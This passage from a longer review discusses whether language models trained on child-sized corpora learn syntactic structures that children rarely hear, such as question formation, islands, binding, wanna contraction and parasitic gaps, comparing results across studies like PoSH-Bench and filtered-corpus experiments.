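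Nobody can yet make such comparisons for most languages. *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) collects child-appropriate text in 45 languages. Nine languages have the equivalent of 100 million English words, 15 have 10 million and 21 have 1 million. On a test of grammatical agreement, models trained to predict the next word scored 71% to 94% in the tested languages from the largest group and 59% to 82% in those from the smallest. Jumelet and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the amount of text. The kind of text also varies, from some of the smallest corpora, which are nearly all transcribed speech, to the largest, which contain many subtitles and books. Jumelet and colleagues also cite work on German by Bunzeck and colleagues, in which models learned syntax better from complex sentences and words better from fragments.

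### Speech to children or speech in general

Wikipedia differs from child-directed speech in being both written and intended for adults. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and Matusevych (2026) separated these two differences by also training models on adult conversation. They disrupted the syntax of the training text and measured how well models still learned verb meanings. Models trained on either kind of speech coped better with the disruption than models trained on writing, so an advantage previously credited to child-directed speech may belong to speech in general.

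In *Learning to Understand Child-directed and Adult-directed Speech*, Gelderloos, Chrupała and Alishahi (2020) trained models on recorded speech instead of transcripts. Child-directed speech helped early in training, but models trained on adult-directed speech caught up and generalised better. The pattern was the same with synthetic voices, so at least part of it came from the words and sentences rather than from how adults pronounce them to children. However, the models were trained to extract meaning, and their grammar was not tested.

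### What this means for innate biases

At least for what a transcript can record, these results weaken one defense of the view that a general learner is enough, which is that the models fail because children hear unusually informative language. Feng, Goodman and Frank conclude that children's advantage comes from learning more efficiently, not from better data. That more efficient learning need not involve an innate bias specific to language.

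Several successes with child-sized amounts of text, including the Wikipedia-trained LSTM that learned questions with *what*, used adult writing. If Wikipedia teaches agreement better than child-directed speech does, these successes may overstate what a child's input can teach. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues include Wikipedia-trained models in their test of structures that children rarely hear.

According to Binyamin and Sulem, Mueller and Linzen found in 2023 that small models needed far less child-directed speech than Wikipedia or web text to learn to prefer hierarchical rules, in tests that included forming questions. Yedetore and colleagues found no consistent gain in this preference from training on CHILDES, but they used different model designs. Average grammar scores cannot settle this disagreement, because a model can score well on them without preferring the hierarchical rule.

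Bazin and colleagues infer that models and children learn differently. Their inference assumes that the kind of text matters to children, and the evidence for that is divided. Haga, Fukatsu and colleagues (2024), in *BabyLM Challenge*, cite experiments in which four-month-olds preferred listening to child-directed speech and infants found it easier to divide into words. They also cite Rowe's study of 50 parents and children, in which children's vocabulary grew faster when parents used richer vocabulary and storytelling, not simpler speech. None of these studies measured grammar. Padovani and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Kempe and colleagues, who found little evidence that child-directed speech benefits children, and only in narrow areas such as intonation, which transcripts leave out. If child-directed speech does little for children's grammar, models that gain little from it are like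 children in this respect.

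## How models trained on child-sized input handle structures children rarely hear

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is strongest for structures that children rarely hear, but these structures contribute little to scores on most grammar tests. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues therefore built PoSH-Bench, a set of minimal pairs for four structures that linguists have long cited as evidence of innate knowledge. They trained small models on child-sized corpora after removing the sentences that could teach these structures directly, so anything the models learned about them had to come from indirect evidence.

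### The four structures

These examples follow the templates in PoSH-Bench:

| Structure | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Can the boy who has seen the dog find the ball? | Has the boy who seen the dog can find the ball? |
| Islands | What did the girl drop while opening the box? | What did the girl drop the box while opening? |
| Binding | The man said that John's sister hurt herself. | The man said that John's sister hurt himself. |
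| *Wanna* | When does Mary wanna sleep? | Who does Mary wanna sleep? |

The question pair contrasts the hierarchical rule with the linear one, and the island pair tests whether a question word can move out of a *while* clause.

Binding concerns which noun a reflexive, a word like *himself*, can refer to. A reflexive normally refers to the subject of its own clause, which in the example is the whole phrase "John's sister". *The man* is outside the clause and *John* is only part of the subject, so *himself* has nothing to refer to. A learner who ignored phrase structure might link it to either man.

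Speakers often shorten *want to* to *wanna*. "Who do you want to kiss?" can become "Who do you wanna kiss?", but "Who do you want to kiss you?" cannot become "Who do you wanna kiss you?" In the question that can't be shortened, *who* is the subject of *kiss* and belongs between *want* and *to*. On the standard analysis, a silent copy of *who* stays there and blocks the contraction. The other question also has a silent element there, the understood subject of *kiss*, but it does not block the contraction. Since a child can't hear either element, it is unclear how they could learn the difference, as Getz explains in *Acquiring wanna*.

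The *wanna* templates in PoSH-Bench change the question word rather than replacing *wanna* with *want to*, because *want to* is much more common in every training corpus and a model could choose it for that reason alone. "Who does Mary wanna sleep?" is ungrammatical because *who* could only be the subject of *sleep*.

The sentence pairs cover questions, islands and binding, divided into nine types with 500 pairs each. Yang and colleagues chose words that are common in both child-oriented text and Wikipedia, so that neither kind of training text would give a model an advantage. GPT-5.4, a large model from OpenAI, identified the grammatical sentence more than 90% of the time on every type, so the pairs have recognisable answers.

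### Removing the direct evidence

The child-oriented corpora contain 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. About three-quarters of the text in the three smaller ones is speech, but Bazin and colleagues point out that the share addressed to children falls as the corpora grow, from about 40% to 18% at 50 million words. The largest corpus has more written text, including short stories generated by a language model.

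A program parsed every sentence and removed questions whose subject contained a relative clause, like "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?", and sentences with at least two nouns or pronouns before a reflexive. These made up 0.22% and 0.067% of sentences, or roughly 3,000 questions and 1,000 sentences with reflexives in the 10-million-word corpus of 1.4 million sentences. The filter was designed to remove too much rather than too little, so fewer sentences than this actually distinguish the rules.

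The filter had nothing to remove for islands and *wanna* contraction, because both constraints forbid certain sentences and no grammatical sentence directly shows that another is impossible.

Yang and colleagues then checked the remaining data. In a sample of 1,000 questions with at least two auxiliaries, they found none that contradicted the linear rule. In 1,000 sentences with reflexives, they found six from which a model could learn binding, such as "People like her don't often get themselves murdered", where *themselves* refers to *people* although *her* is nearer. They estimated that about 30 such sentences remained among 1.5 million.

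For comparison, they made a second version of each corpus of up to 50 million words, with the same number of sentences but with the direct evidence restored at its natural rate. They did not filter the 100-million-word corpus, because that is more than a young child hears. They also used Wikipedia corpora of each size. On every corpus they trained three GPT-2-type transformers and three LSTMs from different random starts, along with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. They scored the pairs by perplexity.

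### What the models learned

The table shows the scores of transformers trained on the filtered corpora, except at 100 million words, where the corpus includes the direct evidence. The last column shows the original GPT-2, which has the same design but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

| Structure | 10 million | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
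| Question formation | 55.7% | 54.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 57.6% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| *Wanna* | 77.7% | 70.1% | 84.9% | 92.1% | 43.6% |

Scores on islands, binding and *wanna* improved with more text, although the *wanna* scores varied a lot between random starts. Scores on question formation, the structure at the centre of the debate, did not improve at all. The transformers were close to guessing on it even with ten times as much text and the direct evidence included. Transformers can do better, as GPT-2 did, but only with far more text than any child hears. GPT-2 scored below chance on *wanna*, probably because people seldom write the word. It occurs in only 0.011% of the sentences in the largest Wikipedia corpus.

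Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can find hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone, because their scores on all four structures were significantly above chance at 10 million words. The other models' scores make this conclusion less secure. These are the results on the filtered corpus of 50 million words:

| Structure | Transformer | LSTM | 5-gram model |
|---|---|---|---|
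| Islands | 72% | 83% | 61% |
| Question formation | 54% | 46% | 57% |
| Binding | 65% | 55% | 43% |
| *Wanna* | 85% | 64% | 75% |

The 5-gram model beat the transformers on question formation at every corpus size, although it was much worse at predicting ordinary text. Since the 5-gram model uses only short word sequences, a score of 54% or 56% is not evidence that a transformer has begun to learn the hierarchical rule.

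Binding and *wanna* are better evidence, because the transformers scored at least 10 points higher than the 5-gram model at 50 million words. The *wanna* score could still be misleading, though, because the two sentences in each pair differ only in the question word. A model that assigned a higher probability to *when* than to *who* at the start of a question would pass many pairs without having learned anything about *wanna*.

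### Harder and easier pairs of the same kind

The scores for single pair types show more about what the transformers had learned:

| Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical version | 10 million | 50 million | 100 million | 5-gram, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the girl drop while opening the box? | "drop the box while opening" | 74% | 91% | 94% | 82% |
| Who did the boy say that Mary saw? | "whether Mary saw" | 94% | 84% | 85% | 75% |
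| Who did the boy who saw Mary help? | "who saw help Mary" | 37% | 42% | 65% | 27% |
| The girl said that the man hurt himself. | "herself" | 61% | 80% | 91% | 36% |
| The man said that John's sister hurt herself. | "himself" | 45% | 50% | 55% | 50% |

The two island types with high scores both contain short-range clues. "While opening?" ends with a verb that lacks its object, and "say that" is more common than "say whether". The 5-gram model could use these clues, and it passed most of the pairs. The remaining island type asks about something inside a clause that describes the subject ("who saw"), and the transformers scored below chance on it until they were trained on 100 million words.

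The improvement in binding came almost entirely from sentences like "The girl said that the man hurt himself", where the right noun is the nearest one. The other binding type includes sentences like "The girl said that the man who saw the woman hurt himself", where the nearest noun is the wrong one. A learner that matched each reflexive to the nearest noun would fail these but pass pairs like "John's sister hurt herself", so it would score about 50% if the test contained equal numbers of each. The transformers scored 55% with 100 million words, and GPT-2 scored only 59%. This suggests they had learned to match a reflexive to a nearby noun, but not that the whole subject decides its form.

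In question formation, the easiest pairs had clauses like "who has seen the dog", where the noun being described does the seeing. Scores on these pairs were about 60% at most corpus sizes. When the noun was the object, as in "the boy who the girl has seen", the transformers were at chance even with 100 million words, whether or not *who* was included. Children also find these object clauses harder to understand.

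These results support part of what Yang and colleagues claim. Some knowledge of islands and binding can be learned from child-sized text, and innate syntax is not the only possible source of it. But the transformers failed on the types that depend most on phrase structure. Yang and colleagues say that learning as efficiently as children requires biases their models lacked, and adding some biases in a further experiment did not consistently improve performance on PoSH-Bench.

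### Wikipedia against child-oriented text

Overall, the models learned more from the child-oriented corpora than from Wikipedia, the opposite of what Padovani and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement. Yang and colleagues suggest that their corpora were more varied because they included more than child-directed speech. The result also depends heavily on *wanna*, which rarely appears in Wikipedia. Transformers trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia scored 26% on *wanna*.

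Yang and colleagues write that the child-oriented corpora also did better on question formation, but among their transformers, the Wikipedia models scored highest at every size, between 59% and 61%. Wikipedia sentences average 23 words instead of 7, so they contain many more subjects with clauses inside them, though few questions. Training on these subjects may have helped the models treat each one as a unit, but a score of 61% is still far from consistent use of the question-formation rule.

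### Why removing direct evidence made little difference

Putting the direct evidence back hardly changed the transformers' scores on the two structures it concerned:

| Structure and corpus size | Without direct evidence | With direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation, 10 million words | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| Question formation, 50 million words | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| Binding, 10 million words | 52.8% | 53.4% |
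| Binding, 50 million words | 65.1% | 62.1% |

This could mean that indirect evidence is enough and the rare direct examples add nothing, or that the model learns the structure from neither. The second explanation fits question formation better, because the models scored little better than chance with or without the direct examples. A few thousand of these examples were not enough for the models, which also weakens the claim that a few hundred would be enough for a child with no better biases. For binding, the models did learn something without direct examples, though perhaps only to look at the nearest noun.

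Scores changed more where the filter had removed nothing relevant. Transformers trained on 10 million words scored 78% on *wanna* when the questions and reflexives were filtered out and 65% when they were left in. Yang and colleagues suggest that questions with *wanna* stood out more once other questions were gone. However, the filter removed only about three sentences in a thousand, which can hardly have changed the proportions. Differences between random starts are a simpler explanation, and they make it hard to detect any small effect of direct evidence.

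Other researchers have found clearer signs of learning from indirect evidence, mostly with more text. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) trained transformers and LSTMs on Wikipedia text from which they had removed the constructions they would later test, such as subjects with a prepositional phrase attached (*Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*). Removing this direct evidence had only modest effects on grammar scores across 15 phenomena from BLiMP. The transformers were better at predicting text, but the LSTMs did equally well on grammar.

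The filters for plural nouns, passives, and agreement between words like *this* and their nouns removed a construction only when it contained the words used in the test. The training data could therefore still include the same construction with different words, which makes these cases weaker analogies to a child who never hears a structure.

### What the indirect evidence consists of

Showing that a model learns without direct evidence does not identify the sentences it learns from. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for them with influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributed to a model's behaviour. In simplified form:

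effect of removing sentence *i* ≈ (1/N) × qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here N is the number of training sentences. The vector gᵢ describes how changes to the model's parameters would affect its errors on sentence *i*, and q describes the same for the grammar test. If the two vectors point the same way, training on the sentence also helps with the test. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sensitive the model is to changes in different parameters.

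Dai and colleagues used the same kind of model and the same 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences as Patil and colleagues. For each of the 15 phenomena, they ranked every sentence by influence, set aside the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, and trained new models on the rest. Test scores fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The difference was in the same direction for all 15 phenomena and all five models they tried.

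Direct evidence made up a median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences. For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence to compare, removing 60,000 direct-evidence sentences did less damage than removing the indirect ones. This helps explain why filtering changes so little, at least for models like these.

Influential sentences tended to share part of the tested structure. For binding, one was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive and a subject but no describing clause that could cause confusion. Influential sentences were only slightly more likely than random ones to share words with the test. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon also hurt performance on related phenomena more than on unrelated ones, which suggests that the models applied some of what they learned about one structure to another.

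The largest drops came on phenomena the models had barely learned, where removing sentences may just have changed how they responded to the test's templates. Dai and colleagues have not yet applied the method to child-directed speech, so nobody knows whether a child's input contains as many useful sentences of this kind.

### A rare construction learned from commoner ones

English speakers say "a beautiful five days", although normally *a* goes with a singular noun and the number comes before the adjective. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found 2,448 examples of this construction in the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, or about 0.02% of its utterances. Yang and colleagues' filter found questions at ten times that rate.

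Misra and Mahowald trained transformers with and without these examples. To pass a test item, a model had to score the correct phrase above four altered versions:

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | a beautiful five days |
| Order changed | a five beautiful days |
| No article | beautiful five days |
| No adjective | a five days |
| No number | a beautiful days |

The models passed about 70% of items after training on the full corpus and 47% after training without any examples of the construction. Models using sequences of two or four words passed none. Misra and Mahowald calculated chance as 6.25% by treating the four comparisons in each item as independent, but all four share the same correct phrase. A learner that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time. The models trained without examples therefore still beat chance, but by about 27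 percentage points rather than 41.

To find the source of this knowledge, they also removed related phrases such as "a few days is all we need", in which a plural also behaves like a singular. This lowered the likelihood the models assigned to unseen examples of the construction by 36.5% on average, while removing the same amount of other text had little effect. When the models did see examples, variety in the adjectives, numbers and nouns helped them more than repetition.

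Direct evidence matters more in some cases than in others. Yao, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, studied the choice between "give Mary the book" and "give the book to Mary". People tend to put the shorter phrase first, and so did models that had never seen either pattern. The models probably picked up this preference from word order in other sentences, but direct evidence also affected their human-like preferences.

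These experiments show that a general learner can acquire a rare structure from common ones, but not that it can learn every rare structure this way. "A beautiful five days" resembles phrases that the models had seen, whereas simple questions fit both the linear rule and the hierarchical one.

### Gaps and islands in a four-way test

A pair test of islands can be passed with a short-range clue, so Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, used the four-way design that Wilcox and colleagues had applied to questions with *what*. They trained GPT-2 models on BabyLM corpora of 10 and 100 million words and calculated this score, in which S is surprisal:

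score = [S(filler, no gap) − S(no filler, no gap)] − [S(filler, gap) − S(no filler, gap)]

Suppose that *a gazelle* has a surprisal of 11 bits in "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise" and 8 bits when *that* replaces *what*. Suppose also that, when *a gazelle* is removed, *at sunrise* has a surprisal of 5 bits with *what* and 9 bits with *that*. The score is (11 − 8) − (5 − 9) = 7 bits. A high score means that the model has learned the dependency, and the score should be lower inside an island.

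The model trained on 10 million words showed no statistically reliable sign of the full dependency in any construction. The model trained on 100 million words learned the dependency for objects, even when extra words separated filler and gap, and showed some sensitivity to islands that begin with *whether*. In adjunct islands it predicted a gap after a filler just as it did elsewhere, so it had not learned that these islands block the dependency.

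A very similar model trained on a corpus of the same size scored 94% on the adjunct pairs in PoSH-Bench. Chang and colleagues' model also passed when they only compared the surprisal of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Passing this comparison therefore does not show that a model has learned which positions a filler cannot be linked to.

Chang and colleagues found that the smaller corpus already contained 4,145 sentences with adjunct clauses and the larger one 20,115. They then added 100 more to each, all grammatical and without fillers or gaps. The larger model improved on one test, but neither fully learned the constraint. Training for up to 20 epochs gave unstable results, with models losing some patterns and gaining others.

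They take the failures as support for the idea that people have innate biases the models lack, but leave the poverty-of-the-stimulus question open. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Each construction had only 20 test items, so a real but modest effect could easily miss statistical significance. Even the original GPT-2 did not pass every test, so a small model's failure may reflect its design or the test as much as the child-sized corpus.

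Other studies raise doubts about how general the models' knowledge is. In *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) controlled what their models saw and found that the models told good sentences from bad by relying on surface features of the input, not on a generalisation shared by different kinds of filler. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) adds that Chang and colleagues tested only questions with words like *what*, which children hear often, and that rarer constructions would be a better test of shared knowledge. Small models also failed Lan and colleagues' tests with two gaps, which are one of these rarer constructions.

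### More on *wanna*

In *Do BabyLMs Wanna Learn Wanna Contraction?*, Noh and Song (2026) tested 24 models from the 2024 BabyLM Challenge and four standard models, including BERT and GPT-2, on the *wanna* constraint, which rules out *wanna* when *who* belongs between *want* and *to*. The test sentences were based on CHILDES and included both acceptable and unacceptable uses. The standard models were almost perfectly consistent. The BabyLM models were only modestly sensitive to the constraint, and did better when they had more training text and when the verb after *wanna* was common. Only models that use the words on both sides of a gap, as masked models do, captured the constraint.

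GPT-2 scores nearly perfectly here but gets 44% on PoSH-Bench. The two tests change different parts of the sentence, so at least one of them must be measuring something besides the constraint. Because their results for the same model differ so much, neither test can establish whether small models have learned the constraint.

Common verbs matter for children too. Earlier work credited children with knowing the constraint on *wanna* and attributed that knowledge to innate grammar. In two experiments, however, Getz found that children do not use *wanna* as adults do, and that their error rates depend on how frequent the following verb is. If children learn the constraint gradually and from particular verbs, a model that does the same is not failing in an obviously unhuman way.

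### Comparing models with children of different ages

To judge the models against children, Yang and colleagues collected results from earlier experiments. Ages are in years and months:

| Structure | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 38% (3;2 to 4;7) | 80% (4;7 to 5;11) |
| Binding | 57.5% (4;0 to 4;6) | 89.4% (6;0 to 6;6) |
| Adjunct islands | 67% (3) | 78% (4) |
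| Islands in describing clauses | 55.3% (3 to 4) | 92.5% (4 to 5) |

The transformers trained on 10 million words scored 53% on binding, a little below the four-year-olds. Even with 100 million words they reached only 73%, while children score near 90% by age six, when by most estimates they have heard far fewer than 100 million words. The models appear to do better than children on adjunct islands, scoring 91% after 50 million words, but adjunct islands are the type with a short-range clue.

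The comparison is rough because the percentages come from different tasks. The children had to produce sentences or act out their meaning with toys, so guessing would not necessarily score 50%, as it does for the models. In the binding experiments, children showed whom they thought a reflexive referred to. The models only had to assign a higher probability to the correct choice of *himself* or *herself*, and could fail if they had not learned which nouns are usually male or female.

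The difference matters most for questions. The 38% and 80% come from Crain and Nakayama's experiment, where children made errors such as doubling auxiliaries and restarting sentences, but never the linear error, which is the only wrong answer in PoSH-Bench. Given the same choice as the models, even the youngest children would probably have picked the hierarchical question almost every time. Ambridge and colleagues later recorded a few linear errors, but too few to bring children close to the models' 52% to 56%.

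## Whether failures come from the input or from the learner

Models trained on child-sized corpora score near chance on yes/no questions whose subject contains a clause, but the cause is unclear from the score alone. The text may hold too little evidence for a learner without the right bias, or the evidence may be there but these networks cannot use it. Researchers try to separate the two explanations by changing either the text or the learner while keeping the other fixed. They can train the same network on richer text and see whether it learns the structure, or keep the text and change the network's design, its training objective or what it has learned beforehand.

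### Sentences with two gaps

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy found that neural networks learn to link a question word to its gap and respect most island constraints. In response, Lan and colleagues changed the training text and looked at two constructions in which a second gap makes an otherwise ungrammatical sentence grammatical.

In "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon", *who* is linked to a gap after *talking to*. That gap is inside the subject of *is going to annoy*, and subjects are islands, so the sentence is ungrammatical. Replacing *you* with a second gap makes it grammatical. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon" means that talking to a certain person will soon annoy that same person. Linguists call the gap inside the subject a parasitic gap because it depends on the second gap.

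The second construction is across-the-board movement. "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon" is ungrammatical because *who* leaves a gap in only one of the two phrases joined by *and*. "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is grammatical because it has a gap in both.

Both constructions are hard for a learner that has mastered the ordinary pattern of one gap for each question word. When the learner reaches *annoy*, *who* already has a gap, so the pattern predicts an object. The learner will prefer the grammatical version only if it has learned that a second gap can share the same question word.

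Lan and colleagues tested seven models, and estimated how long a child hearing 30,000 words a day would need to hear as much:

| Models | Tokens of training text | Time for a child to hear as much |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM and transformer trained on speech to children | 8.6 million | 10 months |
| LSTM and transformer trained on Wikipedia | 90 million | 8 years |
| GPT-2 | 8 billion | 730 years |
| GPT-3 | 114 billion | 10,300 years |
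| GPT-J, an open model | 402 billion | 36,540 years |

For each pair, they compared the probabilities of *soon* and *you* at the point where the sentences diverge. A model passed if it gave *soon* the higher probability, however small the margin. They chose this lenient criterion because failing an easy test is stronger evidence against a model. To ensure the result did not depend on a few words, they generated 8,064 sets of sentences with parasitic gaps and 6,624 with across-the-board movement.

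GPT-3 did best, with 40.9% on parasitic gaps and 71.6% on across-the-board movement. None of the other six models scored above 18.1% on the first or 30.1% on the second. They included GPT-J, which was trained on more than three times as much text as GPT-3, so GPT-3's lead must come partly from its greater size or the further training that OpenAI gave it. Scores this far below 50% show that the models consistently favored an object rather than guessing.

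That expectation might have little to do with grammar, because *you* is a very common word. Lan and colleagues therefore borrowed the four-way design of Wilcox and colleagues, which adds sentences with *that* in place of *who*, such as "I know that John met Bob recently and is going to annoy you soon". Here the version with *you* is the grammatical one. They measured how strongly a model leaned towards a gap in each case:

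Δ = surprisal of *you* − surprisal of *soon*

A model passes this second test if Δ is higher after *who* than after *that*. Suppose the surprisals of *you* and *soon* are 4 and 7 bits after *who*, so Δ is −3, and 3 and 9 bits after *that*, so Δ is −6. This model fails the first test because *you* has the lower surprisal in both sentences, but it passes the second because Δ is 3 bits higher after *who*.

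Six of the seven models did better on the second test than on the first, but only GPT-3 and GPT-J did convincingly well. GPT-2 scored below 80%, and the models trained on Wikipedia text, which were closest to a child in the amount of input they received, did much worse. Lan and colleagues conclude that the results do not support the claim that a neutral learner could acquire the whole pattern from what a child hears.

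### Adding the missing sentences

The failures could still come from the networks rather than from their training data. To test this, Lan and colleagues added 200 sentences illustrating the two constructions to the Wikipedia corpus, which has roughly 3.3 million sentences, and retrained the transformer. The added sentences were simpler than the test sentences, so the model could not pass by memorising them. One addition was "I know who John saw yesterday and kissed today", while a test sentence might end "and is going to complain to Patricia about soon".

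| Construction and test | Original Wikipedia text | Enriched text |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, *soon* against *you* | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, *who* against *that* | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Across-the-board, *soon* against *you* | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board, *who* against *that* | 56.7% | 97.2% |

On the more lenient test, the retrained model scored higher on across-the-board movement than networks trained on far more text. Lan and colleagues infer that this design can approximate the pattern when its training text shows it clearly, so the earlier failure was at least partly due to what the text lacked. But on the stricter test, the model still predicted an object in nearly 95% of the sentences with parasitic gaps.

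Lan and colleagues call their conclusion tentative for several reasons. Nobody can directly determine what the network has learned or be certain that its biases are neutral, though they think any bias probably favours the patterns of real languages, since engineers developed these designs to capture those patterns. Wikipedia may also contain other evidence for the two constructions that this network could not use but a better learner could. They retrained the network from only one random start, and random starts made a large difference in many of the experiments on child-sized models.

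The added sentences may also have taught the model a shortcut. They began with "I know who John", as the test sentences did, and ended with a verb and a time word. A network could learn that *who* near the start makes *soon* likely and *you* unlikely later in such a sentence, without connecting either gap to *who*. Lan and colleagues mention this possibility for the more lenient test and set it aside. The result would have been more convincing if the added sentences had opened differently from the test sentences.

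Even a perfect score after retraining would leave much of the dispute open. Both defenders and opponents of innate biases expect a neutral learner to succeed when it gets plenty of direct evidence. They disagree about whether some neutral learner could learn the pattern from the indirect evidence in ordinary text. Successful retraining shows that the network can learn the pattern, which makes its first failure more informative, but it does not show that every neutral learner would have failed on the original text.

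### Whether later models succeed

Every model that Ziv and colleagues tested except LLaMA 3.2 preferred the ungrammatical sentences in most pairs. Models larger than LLaMA 3.2 do well in English. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, asked models including GPT-4 and the 405-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3 to rate sentences from 1 to 5. The 80 sets of sentences, in English and Norwegian, included "Which organization did you donate money to it because you believed in?", where *it* wrongly fills the gap after *to* that the parasitic gap after *in* depends on.

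GPT-4 gave almost exactly the expected ratings to the English parasitic gaps and yes/no questions. For across-the-board movement, its ratings matched the expected ones on 83% of the English items but only 29% of the Norwegian ones. Johnsen takes the results to support the view that grammar can be learned from the forms of sentences alone. They support it for a learner with an enormous amount of text. If GPT-4 was trained on much less Norwegian than English, the weak Norwegian result fits the idea that the amount of text matters.

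Ziv and colleagues are wary of ratings obtained by asking a model directly, because they see no particular reason to think its answers draw on any internal notion of grammaticality. They also note that the newest models may have been trained on linguistics papers that discuss another textbook pattern. Despite these concerns, models with the same general design as the small ones can handle these constructions, so the small models' failures do not come from a design that rules the constructions out. *Filling in the Mechanisms* reports that altering models' internal states revealed signs that common and rare constructions with gaps share one representation, but the models needed far more input than people do to develop it.

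### Text that favours the hierarchical rule

Adding examples of the structure under test supplies direct evidence. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, withheld all direct evidence and varied the indirect kind. They worked with an artificial English of about 70 words, using a design that McCoy, Frank and Linzen introduced in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (2018). A network learns to turn some statements into questions and to copy others unchanged. All the questions in training fit both rules:

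| | Statement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Training, both rules | My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| Test, hierarchical rule | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |
| Test, linear rule | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |

Qin and colleagues varied only the statements that their transformers copied, and trained 50 networks from different random starts on each version of the data. When no copied statement had a clause inside its subject, all 50 networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule, even if many of the statements had a clause at the end. When every copied statement had a clause inside its subject, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule, although they had never seen a question made from such a statement.

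When a clause comes at the end of a sentence, each verb is close to its own subject, so a network can predict verbs well from the nearest noun. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the clause separates *unicorn* from *does*. To predict *does*, the network has to keep track of two verbs and link each to the right noun, and phrase structure is an efficient way to do that. It can then use the same structure to form questions.

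The balance of sentence types also mattered when Qin and colleagues trained networks to change verbs from past to present tense, which requires finding each verb's subject. If only 5% of the training sentences had a clause inside the subject, most networks made the verb agree with the nearest noun. Most learned the correct rule when the share reached half. With mixtures of the two types, some networks switched back and forth between the rules during training. Those that settled followed either the hierarchical rule or the linear one almost every time. Networks also needed many different sentence structures, because with only a few they memorised patterns and learned no rule.

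These results identify a kind of indirect evidence that is probably rare in the short sentences of child-directed speech. They may also help explain why training on Wikipedia gave transformers a slight advantage on questions in PoSH-Bench. However, in some of the artificial training sets, half or more of the examples had a clause inside the subject, while real text mixes such sentences with many other kinds. The experiment shows that this evidence can be decisive for a transformer, but not how much of it a child would need.

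### Networks built around trees

Other researchers keep the text fixed and change the learner. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues compared six network designs: an LSTM, a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM) and a simple recurrent network (an older type), each with and without attention. They trained each design from 100 random starts on each of two artificial languages, producing 1,200 networks in all. Only the GRU with attention clearly tended to move the main auxiliary. Most LSTMs moved the first auxiliary nearly every time.

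McCoy and colleagues trained classifiers on the networks' representations of whole statements, and the classifiers could identify the main auxiliary from the representations of every GRU and LSTM. These networks therefore had the information needed for the hierarchical rule even when they followed the linear one and moved the wrong auxiliary. Berwick and colleagues raised this possibility against Perfors and colleagues, suggesting that a learner could know the phrases and still move the first auxiliary. In the second artificial language, auxiliaries agreed with their subjects, which gave a further clue to phrase structure, and all six types of network became more likely to choose the main auxiliary.

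In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), the same researchers asked whether any network had a hierarchical bias that extended beyond questions. They added the task of changing past-tense verbs to the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "My zebra by the yaks swims", but a network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will write *swim*. They also built tree-based networks, which combine neighbouring words and phrases step by step, following the sentence's phrase structure, into one list of numbers that represents the whole sentence. These networks then generate the output from that list, following the output's phrase structure. The researchers supplied the correct structures.

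The figures below are the shares of test sentences on which a typical network (the median of 100) chose the auxiliary or verb form that the hierarchical rule requires:

| Network | Questions | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 2% | 4% |
| GRU without attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU with attention based on position | 78% | 0% |
| GRU without attention, phrase structure marked by brackets in the text | 35% | 0% |
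| Tree network with wrong trees | 5% | 7% |
| Tree network with correct trees | 99% | 94% |

The GRU that did well on questions failed completely on verbs, so its success on questions did not come from a general preference for phrase structure. Only the tree network with correct trees followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. Marking phrase structure in the text with brackets was not enough, and neither was using a tree-shaped network whose trees always branched to the right. Another network, designed to learn its own trees, moved the main auxiliary only 5% of the time.

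McCoy and colleagues tested whether a network built around trees could learn the linear rule by training it on examples that only that rule fits, and it learned them just as well. Its preference for the hierarchical rule was therefore a bias that evidence could overturn, not a constraint of the kind Chomsky proposed for children.

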